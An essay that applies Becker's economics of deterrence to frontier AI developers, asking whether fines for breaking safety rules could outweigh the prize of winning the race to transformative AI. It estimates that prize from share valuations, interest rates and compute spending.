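# What AI developers think winning the race is worth, and whether any fine could outweigh it

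## How a fine deters, and what it has to exceed

A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more from the fine than it would gain by breaking the rule, so whoever sets the fine needs some idea of the gain. For the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the gain could be very large, because many of them and many of their investors believe they are in a race whose winner will be worth far more than the companies it beats. Whether any fine could outweigh that gain is largely a matter of arithmetic, but the arithmetic starts from beliefs about a technology that nobody has built yet.

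### The race and its rules

That technology is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, gives much the same definition for the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, and reports that most people who encounter it misunderstand it. Some writers apply the term to anything on the scale of electricity, a lower bar that would imply a smaller prize.

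The companies in the race are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released a total of twelve major models from 7 October to 18 November 2026, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi-language news report. In *AI*, a newsletter post, Parekh (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI as tied for the lead and values each at well over a trillion dollars. Siegler (2026) remarks in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the companies tend not to speak of a race in public. He does not settle on a finishing line, which might be AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most of what people can do), RSI (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems), or just the best model of the month.

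A developer in this race could break several kinds of rule, including safety duties in law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that US Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report AI incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of pending bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

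Other rules would limit training itself. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed five principles for a federal law. One of them, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), is "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. One version, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Another principle would let the authorities block training when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

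An international agreement is another possibility. Amodei has urged the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety, but in August 2026 Siegler could find no formal agreement to slow down, even among companies. A treaty would bind governments, which would then have to enforce it on their own developers. Congress has not settled on a law either. At the start of December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of Congress's effort on AI was still unclear.

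Rules like these mostly delay a developer. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that Anthropic has put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model's aims match what its makers intend), and that it plans to try out a 14-day wait of its own. If the law required a 90-day wait and one developer ignored it, that developer could begin its next generation up to three months ahead of an equally good rival that waited. To deter the violation, a fine would have to outweigh that lead.

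### Becker's condition

The standard account of deterrence is an essay that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, and that a later collection reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treats an offence as a choice like any other. People who break the law need not have unusual motives; they face different benefits and costs, and they offend when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and money on something else. He writes the value of an offence as

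p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U stands for how much the offender values a given sum. With probability p the offender ends up with the income less the punishment, and otherwise keeps all of it.

Suppose now that the offender is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about the average outcome and not about the spread. A sure loss of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million are then equally bad. U drops out, and the expression shrinks to Y − p × f. Call the gain G and the fine F. The violation pays as long as G is larger than p × F, the expected penalty, and it stops paying when

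F > G / p.

Suppose a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule and has a one in ten chance of being punished. A $50 million fine is five times the gain, but its expected cost is only $5 million, so the company still comes out $5 million ahead on average. To deter the company, the fine has to exceed $100 million, ten times the gain, because only one violation in ten is punished.

The multiplier, 1/p, is two when the authorities punish half of all violations and a hundred when they punish one in a hundred. Becker gives the same reason for the triple damages that American courts can award against companies that conspire to restrain trade: since some offenders escape, those the courts convict should pay more than the harm they did. Taken literally, a multiplier of three fits a one-in-three chance of punishment.

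Becker's formula also assumes that the offender keeps the gain after paying the fine. If a court could confiscate the gain as well, the fine could fall to G / p − G, or $90 million in the example. A court can confiscate money, but it is less clear how it would take back what a company's engineers had learned from a forbidden training run.

Models of AI companies have the same structure. *Both eyes open* (2023), a model of AI companies and their regulators, finds that a low detection rate requires a stronger punishment. In that model, the regulator punishes an unsafe company by slowing it down instead of fining it, and at the extreme shuts it out of AI development. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) considers companies that copy a rival's model by training on its outputs. It proves that some finite penalty always stops the copying completely, provided that the victim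 or the regulator can detect it reliably. Reliable detection matters because G / p grows without limit as p falls towards zero.

Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral and catching them costs money, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of a very large fine. He also notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme, and that a fine alone is not enough when it exceeds what the offender owns. The second problem is more serious here, because the prize is so large that a fine big enough to outweigh it could exceed a developer's assets.

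### An invented developer

The calculations from here to the end all use one invented company with the same round numbers. It is smaller than today's leaders, and none of its figures are estimates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| V | Prize: how much more the company believes it would be worth if it won the race than if it did not | $1 trillion |
| q | Chance of winning while obeying the rules, as the company or its investors see it | 20% |
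| d | Added chance: how much the violation raises the chance of winning | 1 percentage point |
| G | Gain from the violation: d × V, plus any profit made along the way (here none) | $10 billion |
| p | Probability of punishment: the chance that the authorities detect the violation, prove it and penalise it | 10% |
| F | Required fine: G / p, the point at which the violation becomes a losing bet | $100 billion |
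| E | Market value: the price investors put on all the company's shares | $300 billion |

The company would be worth $100 billion if it lost the race and $1.1 trillion if it won. If it obeys the rules, its expected value is $100 billion plus 20% of $1 trillion, which is the $300 billion that investors pay for it. If it breaks a rule and gets away with it, its chance of winning rises to 21% and its expected value to $310 billion. The difference, $10 billion, is G. G doesn't depend on q, the chance of winning, so a favourite and an outsider gain the same from one extra percentage point if they value the prize equally. The chance of winning is needed, however, to work back from a company's market value to the prize its investors must have in mind.

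A $1 billion fine would have an expected cost to this company of $100 million, a hundredth of the gain. The fine needed to deter it is a third of the company's value.

In ordinary regulation, a company that breaks the rules usually gains only the small amount it saves by not complying. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example under India's data-protection law. Complying costs the company 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), the largest fine for failing to safeguard data is 250 crore, and reputational damage from a scandal would cost another 100 crore. With a 15% chance of a breach that ends in punishment, the expected loss is 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying, and even a 3% chance would make complying worthwhile. An AI developer that believes in the prize for winning the race stands to gain a share of that prize by breaking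 the rules, so a legislator who considers only compliance costs will set the fine far too low.

### Harm or gain

Becker starts from the harm an offence causes rather than the offender's gain, because he wants to minimise the total loss to society and some offences benefit the offender more than they hurt anyone else. If catching offenders cost nothing, the best fine would equal the harm and work as a price. A company whose restraint of trade did more good than harm would pay the fine and carry on, and Becker thinks it should.

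A fine meant to stop an offence altogether should be based on the offender's gain rather than the harm. Becker accepts that if every offence does more harm than it brings in gain, society does best to eliminate the offence, which requires an expected punishment greater than the gain. People who want to forbid a training run usually believe that its harm would exceed its gain. Suppose that a regulator puts the harm from a violation at $2 million and the company stands to gain $10 million. If the chance of punishment is one in ten, a fine of ten times the harm, or $20 million, gives an expected penalty of $2 million. That equals the harm but is less than the gain, so the company goes ahead.

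A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who work on the economics of law, argue in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993) that liability should depend on the victim's harm rather than the offender's gain, because a small error in measuring the gain can leave the offender with a profit. They imagine an act that brings the offender $1,000, which a court mistakes for $950. If the offender has to pay only the estimated gain, the act still yields $50, and the offender goes ahead whether the victim loses $2,000 or $200,000. If liability depends on the harm, a court can badly misjudge a $200,000 loss and still demand far more than $1,000.

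Polinsky and Shavell also compare the two rules in a numerical example. A million people each consider an act whose gain and harm vary independently between $1 and $100, and the court misjudges the gain and the harm by at most $1 each. Social welfare (total gains minus total harms) falls by 32% from its best level if liability is based on the gain, and by less than 1% if it is based on the harm. If the court's error about harm can reach $25 while its error about gain stays within $1, the loss is still 35% under gain-based liability and only 4% under harm-based liability. The published version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (1994), keeps the warning that a small underestimate of the gain can undo deterrence.

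The result is less damaging to gain-based fines than it looks, because it assumes a penalty set exactly equal to the gain, so that any underestimate makes the violation worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell themselves suggest adding a margin wide enough to cover the likely error. In the race to transformative AI, that margin would have to be very wide. A regulator who believed the invented company's prize to be $500 billion would estimate the gain at $5 billion and set the fine at $50 billion, which is half of what it should be and would not deter the company. A mistake about p has the same effect. If the true chance of punishment is 5% and the regulator assumes 10%, the fine is again half of what it should be, and the two mistakes together leave it at a quarter.

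A fine based on harm might avoid these problems if the harm is a catastrophe, since almost any estimate of that harm would exceed the gain. But skipping a safety test usually won't cause an accident, so a court that waits for harm will rarely find any, and after a catastrophe the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Whichever measure a legislature chooses, the amount the company actually risks paying still has to exceed G / p, so the gain is worth estimating even if the law bases fines on harm.

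### When the assumptions fail

Becker's condition assumes a company that calculates, seeks profit and is neutral about risk. If its managers copy their rivals instead of calculating, a higher fine may change little until they see someone pay it. If they fear risk, a fine somewhat below G / p will deter them, but if they enjoy it, the fine must be higher than G / p. Becker thought the evidence on serious crime suggested that offenders like risk, because the likelihood of conviction deterred them more than the severity of the sentence.

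If the company wants something besides profit, the gain includes that too, which can make G larger or smaller. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, which would lower G. He also writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, a belief that could make finishing early worth more to some developers than any share price shows. If the people who decide are not the people who pay, a fine on the company may not affect them. A planned bill by Representative Ro Khanna would address this by threatening employees with criminal penalties. And if the company cannot pay, or the law caps the fine below G / p, the condition fails even if the rest of the theory holds.

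The gain in the formula is the gain as the decision-maker sees it at the time. Suppose that the invented company's prize is really worth $100 billion, a tenth of what its managers believe. A well-informed regulator would put the gain at $1 billion and set the fine a little above $10 billion. The managers would weigh an expected penalty of about $1 billion against a gain of $10 billion, and break the rule. A fine therefore has to be based on the prize that companies and their investors believe in, whether or not it ever materialises.

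## What investors' valuations say about the prize

Frontier developers do not publish what they think winning would be worth, but investors' valuations of the companies include whatever the investors will pay for a chance of winning. Estimating the prize from a valuation requires assumptions about the company's chance of winning and what it would be worth if it lost.

### From a share price to a prize

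A buyer of shares in a company that will either win or lose should pay roughly the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances. If L is what the company would be worth without winning, its market value is about

E = L + q × V

and the prize that investors must have in mind is

V = (E − L) / q.

For the invented company, E − L is $200 billion. Dividing that by its 20% chance of winning gives back the $1 trillion prize.

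Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. If they gave it a 25% chance of winning and thought it would be worthless otherwise, the implied prize would be $6 trillion. With a 10% chance, it would be $15 trillion. Both figures are upper estimates, because part of the valuation reflects an ordinary business that would still be worth something if a rival won. The table shows how the implied prize at this valuation changes with the chance of winning and the company's value if it loses.

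| Worth if it does not win | 10% chance of winning | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $15 trillion | $6 trillion | $3 trillion |
| $500 billion | $10 trillion | $4 trillion | $2 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $5 trillion | $2 trillion | $1 trillion |

Anthropic's ordinary business had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, although the company made a net loss of $23.3 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), a German market report. Investors would pay a good deal for that revenue if they thought it secure, but it may not be. Revenue growth at OpenAI has stalled since the end of September, largely because its GPT-6.2 model had a sluggish debut, according to press reports in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. If one disappointing model can stall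 growth, a developer that fell behind permanently might lose much of its current business, and L would be lower than current sales suggest.

The chance of winning matters less than the table implies. The gain from a violation is d × V, so

G = (d / q) × (E − L).

A regulator who knew by what proportion a violation improves a company's chances would not need to know the original chances to work out what it is worth. For the invented company, one percentage point is a twentieth of its 20% chance, and a twentieth of $200 billion is the same $10 billion as before. In the top row of the table, a violation that improved the company's chances by a twentieth would be worth $75 billion whether investors assumed a 10% chance of a $15 trillion prize or a 25% chance of a $6 trillion prize.

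### Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI

Anthropic is the only publicly traded developer whose share price depends almost entirely on frontier AI. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, which put it above OpenAI for the first time (Fiegerman, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, 2026). In its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, Anthropic priced its shares at $83. On 19 November they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. At that closing price, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion based on outstanding shares and $1.8 trillion fully diluted, which also counts shares it has promised but not yet issued, according to the trade news site The Paypers (2026).

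News reports use both counts, often without specifying which. The $2 trillion in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) and the $1.5 trillion valuation at the offer price in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) fit only the fully diluted count. The $1.63 trillion for 3 December in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* is based on outstanding shares. Scaling both counts from the first day's close makes the prices comparable. The last column assumes a 25% chance of winning and no value otherwise.

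| Date in 2026 | Share price | Outstanding shares | Fully diluted | Implied prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $6 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $8 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $7 trillion |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
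| 4 December, close | $126.00 | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $9 trillion |

The fully diluted count is better for estimating the prize, because the people to whom Anthropic has promised shares would also get part of it.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Its IPO valued it at roughly $1.77 trillion (Betz and Revell, 2026, *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire*), and its opening price on 12 June valued it at $1.96 trillion (WTOP News, 2026, *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire*). The shares rose from $135 to more than $200, fell to about $108, and traded near $132 on 4 December, which made the company worth about $1.8 trillion.

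The prize is hard to estimate from that number. finanzen.at's *What SpaceX Actually Owns, Ranked* (2026) lists the Grok models, the social network X, the Colossus data centres and the coding company Cursor as the AI part of SpaceX. The AI part's revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter, a little over half of the group's total, and the growth came from cloud computing contracts. SpaceX could keep renting out computers even if none of its own models ever took the lead, so its L is large, and the rockets and satellites make it larger.

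OpenAI is still private, so its valuation changes only when it raises money. Its previous round valued it at $852 billion (onvista, *OpenAI*, 2026). It then sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but has since lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By 6 November, it had reportedly raised the first $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

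Adding up the companies' valuations gives a rough check on the assumed chances of winning. If only one company can win, the contenders' chances cannot total more than 100%. If winning is also worth the same to each of them, the prize must be worth at least the total that investors pay for the chance of winning across all the companies. Anthropic at $2.3 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion come to about $3.5 trillion. If half of each valuation reflected ordinary business, the minimum would be about $1.8 trillion, and adding SpaceX or Google would raise it. The check is weak because the people who buy a company's shares tend to be those who rate its chances most highly. If Anthropic's shareholders and OpenAI's each believed their own company had a 60% chance, the sum would overstate what either group thinks the prize is worth.

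### How quickly the estimates moved

In early October, according to The Paypers, prospective buyers put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion. They lowered the figure to $1.4–1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, fell by 6.4%, and the valuations under discussion dropped to $1.2–1.3 trillion, with some investors considering $1.1 trillion. If Anthropic has a 25% chance of winning and is worth nothing otherwise, the implied prize fell from $8 trillion to about $5 trillion in little more than a month. Part of that drop followed a fall in the whole market rather than new information about the company.

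If part of a company's market value comes from ordinary business, the implied prize changes by a larger percentage than the market value does. Suppose the invented company's market value drops by a third, from $300 billion to $200 billion, while its worth as a loser stays at $100 billion and its chance of winning at 20%. The implied prize halves, from $1 trillion to $500 billion, and the fine needed to deter the violation halves too, from $100 billion to $50 billion. When shares rise, the prize and the fine also grow by a larger percentage. A fine that matched the gain implied by Anthropic's lowest price on 25 November would have been far too small nine days later.

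Professional analysts disagree about as widely. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026), an automated summary of analysts' reports, gives price targets from $135 to $300 a share, which value Anthropic at $2.5 trillion to $5.6 trillion, counting fully diluted shares.

A share price can also change because of q rather than V, as trading on 4 December suggests. After a report that OpenAI had ended November about 20% below its revenue target, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fell around 8%, according to NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* Anthropic's shares also fell at first, then recovered and closed 4.1% higher, at a record. Investors may have lowered their estimate of what AI will earn while raising their estimate of Anthropic's chance of earning it. One day's trading cannot confirm that, but it is a reason not to treat every rise in a developer's shares as a rise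 in the value of the prize.

### What interest rates imply

If investors expected an industrial revolution within a few years, that expectation should affect more than AI companies' share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that it should show above all in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, so expecting either outcome should raise real rates.

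In the standard model the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + γ × g + m

where ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly an additional dollar loses its value as people get richer, and m is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless. Chow and colleagues define a good outcome as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Suppose investors were sure that growth would stay at 2% for twenty years and then run at 30% for ten. Average growth would be between 10% and 11%, and with γ equal to one the 30-year real rate would be eight or nine percentage points higher than in an economy that grew at 2% throughout.

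Actual rates were not that high. In a January 2023 forum post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. As evidence that rates follow growth, they use inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They find that higher real rates tend to be followed by higher growth, but concede that the simple correlations are only suggestive.

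Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) cite a 2026 version of the paper that reaches the same conclusion, and report that policymakers at the Federal Reserve have also debated how AI will affect interest rates. In March 2026, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not yet produced the expected rise in rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

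Other economists dispute the link between growth and rates. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, AI that automates most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. In his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he advises caution in treating bond yields as a signal of what markets expect from AI. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to over 20%. If investors already demanded returns like that, today's share prices would imply a much larger prize in future money. At 20% a year, a prize five years away must be two and a half times what investors pay for it now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) has a nearly opposite result for interest rates. In its model,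 households compete for wealth because wealth will decide who commands AI labour, and the interest rate settles at about 35% once transformative AI arrives.

In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tracked US Treasury yields around 15 release events in 2023 and 2024, covering major AI models from five developers. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means the typical release led investors to expect slower growth or to think an extreme outcome less likely. That outcome could be extinction or an abundance so great that money stops mattering. Both affect bond prices in the same way, because a bond would be worthless to its owner in either case. The sample is small and other news arrived in the same weeks, but if the result holds, it suggests that investors took the possibility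 of transformative AI seriously and that new models made them doubt it a little more. A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, keeps the main finding, and Andrews and Farboodi were still revising it in July 2026.

Small probabilities of transformative AI are also hard to detect in bond yields. In Andrews and Farboodi's formula, a one in four chance that either extreme arrives within thirty years adds about one percentage point to the yield of a 30-year bond that pays out at the end, and a one in ten chance adds about a third of a point. Inflation, government borrowing and central banks can move yields by that much. Low rates are good evidence that investors were not confident of transformative AI, but investors may still have given it a small chance.

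None of this makes the valuations of AI companies irrational. Andrews and Farboodi note that an AI company could earn a great deal by doing work slightly more cheaply than people do, without much effect on growth. A prize of a few trillion dollars does not require an industrial revolution. SpaceX became the world's fifth-largest company by market value in June, according to ABC News' *SpaceX stock has soared above its IPO price. Here's why* (2026), so four companies were already worth more.

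Managers may expect a larger prize than their shareholders do. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by WGCU, predicts that AI will transform every sector of the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. An executive who believes that will put V well above what the share price implies. The $6 trillion figure is an upper estimate of what investors think the prize is worth, and managers could still value it more highly.

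### Bubbles, suppliers and limited liability

There are several reasons to doubt the formula's assumption that investors pay only for the two outcomes. Khaleej Times reports that investors who once embraced the boom have become sceptical, because the returns may not justify the spending and the debt. It also quotes an analyst at IPOX, a firm that follows new listings, who thought some of the demand for Anthropic's shares might come from fear of missing out. Index funds, which buy whatever is in an index at any price, could take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the IPO, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), only about a twelfth of those outstanding, and trading in those shares helped to set the price of the rest.

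Every $100 billion of the price that comes from such demand inflates the implied prize, V, by $400 billion if the chance of winning is 25%, and by $1 trillion if it is 10%.

Circular financing is a more specific worry. Alongside its IPO, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to a group of companies that included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Google, all of which make chips or rent out computing. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, and half of that is profit. The chipmaker gets $5 billion back, so it breaks even if the shares are worth only $5 billion. The purchase is then weak evidence of what the chipmaker thinks the developer is worth. Developers' large commitments to buy computing make such deals more tempting to both sides.

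If AI developers' shares are in a bubble, a smaller fine would be enough to outweigh the prize only if the managers know about the bubble. Those managers would expect a smaller prize, but they would still gain from seeming to lead, because a leading company can sell more shares at the inflated price.

The last distortion would exist even if every investor were perfectly rational. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they paid for their shares. Suppose the invented company owes $300 billion and nothing else changes. It is worth $300 billion on average before the debts, so it is worth nothing on average after them. Its shares are still worth $160 billion, because shareholders have a 20% chance of keeping $800 billion, which is the $1.1 trillion from winning less the $300 billion of debt. If the company loses, shareholders get nothing and the lenders are left $200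 billion short.

That $160 billion comes entirely out of the lenders' expected losses. It is a badly misleading measure of the whole venture's value, which must count those losses and any harm to the public that the company could not afford to pay for. Debt also changes how a fine affects shareholders. If the company loses, its shares are worthless with or without the fine, so the fine costs shareholders something only if the company wins.

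## What spending on computing says about the prize

Share prices show what investors would pay for a chance of winning. Managers' spending on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, is better evidence of what they themselves believe. A company that pays for something must value it at least as highly as the money, an inference economists call revealed preference. If a developer spends C to raise its chance of winning by k, it must believe that k × V is at least C, where V is the value of the prize. It must therefore think the prize is worth at least C / k.

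Suppose the invented company spends $20 billion on a data centre because its managers expect it to raise the chance of winning from 20% to 24%. They must then value the prize at $500 billion at least. They actually value it at $1 trillion, which makes the four points worth $40 billion to them, so the spending shows only a minimum. An outsider cannot work out even that minimum without knowing the expected rise in the chance of winning, which developers do not publish. Economists instead assume a rule that links spending to the chance of winning.

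### A contest with four rivals

Gordon Tullock (1980), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, analysed contests in which everyone pays and one contestant wins, such as companies lobbying for a monopoly. In the simplest version, a company's chance of winning is its share of everything the rivals spend, as in a lottery where each dollar buys one ticket. If a company spends x and all the rivals together spend X, its expected profit is

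V × x / X − x.

One more dollar of spending adds V × (X − x) / X² to the value of its chance, and the company stops when that comes to one dollar. If there are n equal rivals, each spends X / n, and the total is

X = V × (n − 1) / n.

Two rivals together spend half of the prize, four spend three quarters, and a large crowd spends nearly all of it.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $725 billion of capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) for 2026. If they were four equal rivals in such a contest, the prize would be $725 billion × 4/3, or about $970 billion. Each would pay $181 billion for a 25% chance worth $242 billion. Raising its chance by one percentage point would cost a company about $9.7 billion, a hundredth of the prize, so a violation that gave it that point for free would save it that much in compute.

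The four companies' spending plans changed during the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks what they told investors. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures in billions of dollars, and the last column converts his totals into an implied prize.

| Forecast as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total | Prize with four equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | at least 140 (estimate) | at least 640 | at least 850 |
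| July 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 | 720–745 | 960–990 |
| October 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 | 960–990 |

Treating the race as a lottery is a guess. If a company's chance depended on the square root of its spending, so that spending four times as much only doubled its odds, the rivals would spend half as much for the same prize, and $725 billion would imply a prize of $1.9 trillion. If spending affected the outcome more than it does in a lottery, the implied prize would be smaller. It could not fall below $725 billion, though, because if equal rivals together spent more than the prize was worth, they would lose money on average, and at least one would do better to drop out.

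### Why the figure misleads

Much of the spending would make sense without any race, because cloud customers pay for computing regardless of who builds the best model. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue rose by 102.6% to $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to $33.2 billion, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. If half of the capital spending is for these customers, the implied prize is also halved, to a little under $500 billion.

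The estimate is also wrong when rivals value winning differently. Suppose winning is worth $2 trillion to one company and $500 billion to another. In the lottery contest, the first spends $320 billion and the second $80 billion. An observer who assumed they valued winning equally would double the $400 billion total and estimate the prize at $800 billion, far less than it is worth to the first company. A fine based on that figure would deter the second company but not the first. The four big spenders are also the wrong group to measure, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their computers, while Amazon builds many for other companies' models.

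The spending also recurs each year. If the rivals had to spend $730 billion a year for five years to win a single prize at the end, the prize would have to be about $4.9 trillion. If each year's best model brought its own reward, the $970 billion would be the value of one year's lead. Spending is still rising. LaC News24's Italian report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the big data-centre operators will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. But adding up the years can overstate the prize. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' lifetime capital spending at over $2 trillion, and they can't get most of it back. A company that regrets spending its first hundred billion may still find it worthwhile to spend another ten billion, so over several years the rivals can spend more than the prize is worth.

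### Contracts that run to 2045

Anthropic owns little of the equipment it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its contracts are therefore better evidence of what it thinks the prize is worth than its capital spending is, but reporters have counted them in very different ways.

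The earliest of these counts comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, which CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint carried, and Fortune both used the public version of 26 October. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* repeats Fortune's figures. Anthropic then amended the filing twice. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports the total from 2 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the one from 10 November.

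| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $475 billion | Mint | Compute capacity over the next seven to ten years, without leased chips |
| At least $518 billion | CNA | Six partners, including $161 billion of chip leases tied to Broadcom |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | $417 billion of signed agreements, plus $125–150 billion reserved for 2028–2031 |
| More than $750 billion | Mint | Compute capacity and chip leases together |
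| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases, as of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, as of 10 November |

The $475 billion figure roughly matches the total of the contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Reuters' larger figure leaves out Nscale and Lambda but includes the Broadcom leases. The Google, Microsoft and SpaceX deals also grew by a combined $60 billion or so between September and November.

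The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). About $214 billion of the $895 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, leaving roughly $680 billion firm. The $120.5 billion for SpaceX is a ceiling, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

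Mint reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI raised its projected spending on computing through 2030 to about $750 billion. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic is the $451.6 billion in costs that EconoTimes says it expects to incur before the end of 2030. The gap may be a poor measure of how their ambitions differ, because OpenAI's projection can include computing it has not yet ordered.

Anthropic's $451.6 billion in computing contracts comes to about $106 billion a year, 1.5 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Since revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, the company could expect to pay for the contracts from ordinary sales. Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that he plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what he thinks possible, so that Anthropic can still pay if demand disappoints. If he has kept to that, the contracts alone don't show that Anthropic expects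 an enormous prize.

How Anthropic uses its compute is a better measure. At least two thirds of its $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If that share held until 2030, about $300 billion of the contracts would go on improving its models. A company with a 25% chance of winning would have to value the prize at $1.2 trillion or more for the race alone to justify that sum. Some of the research also pays for itself through better products, which would lower the figure.

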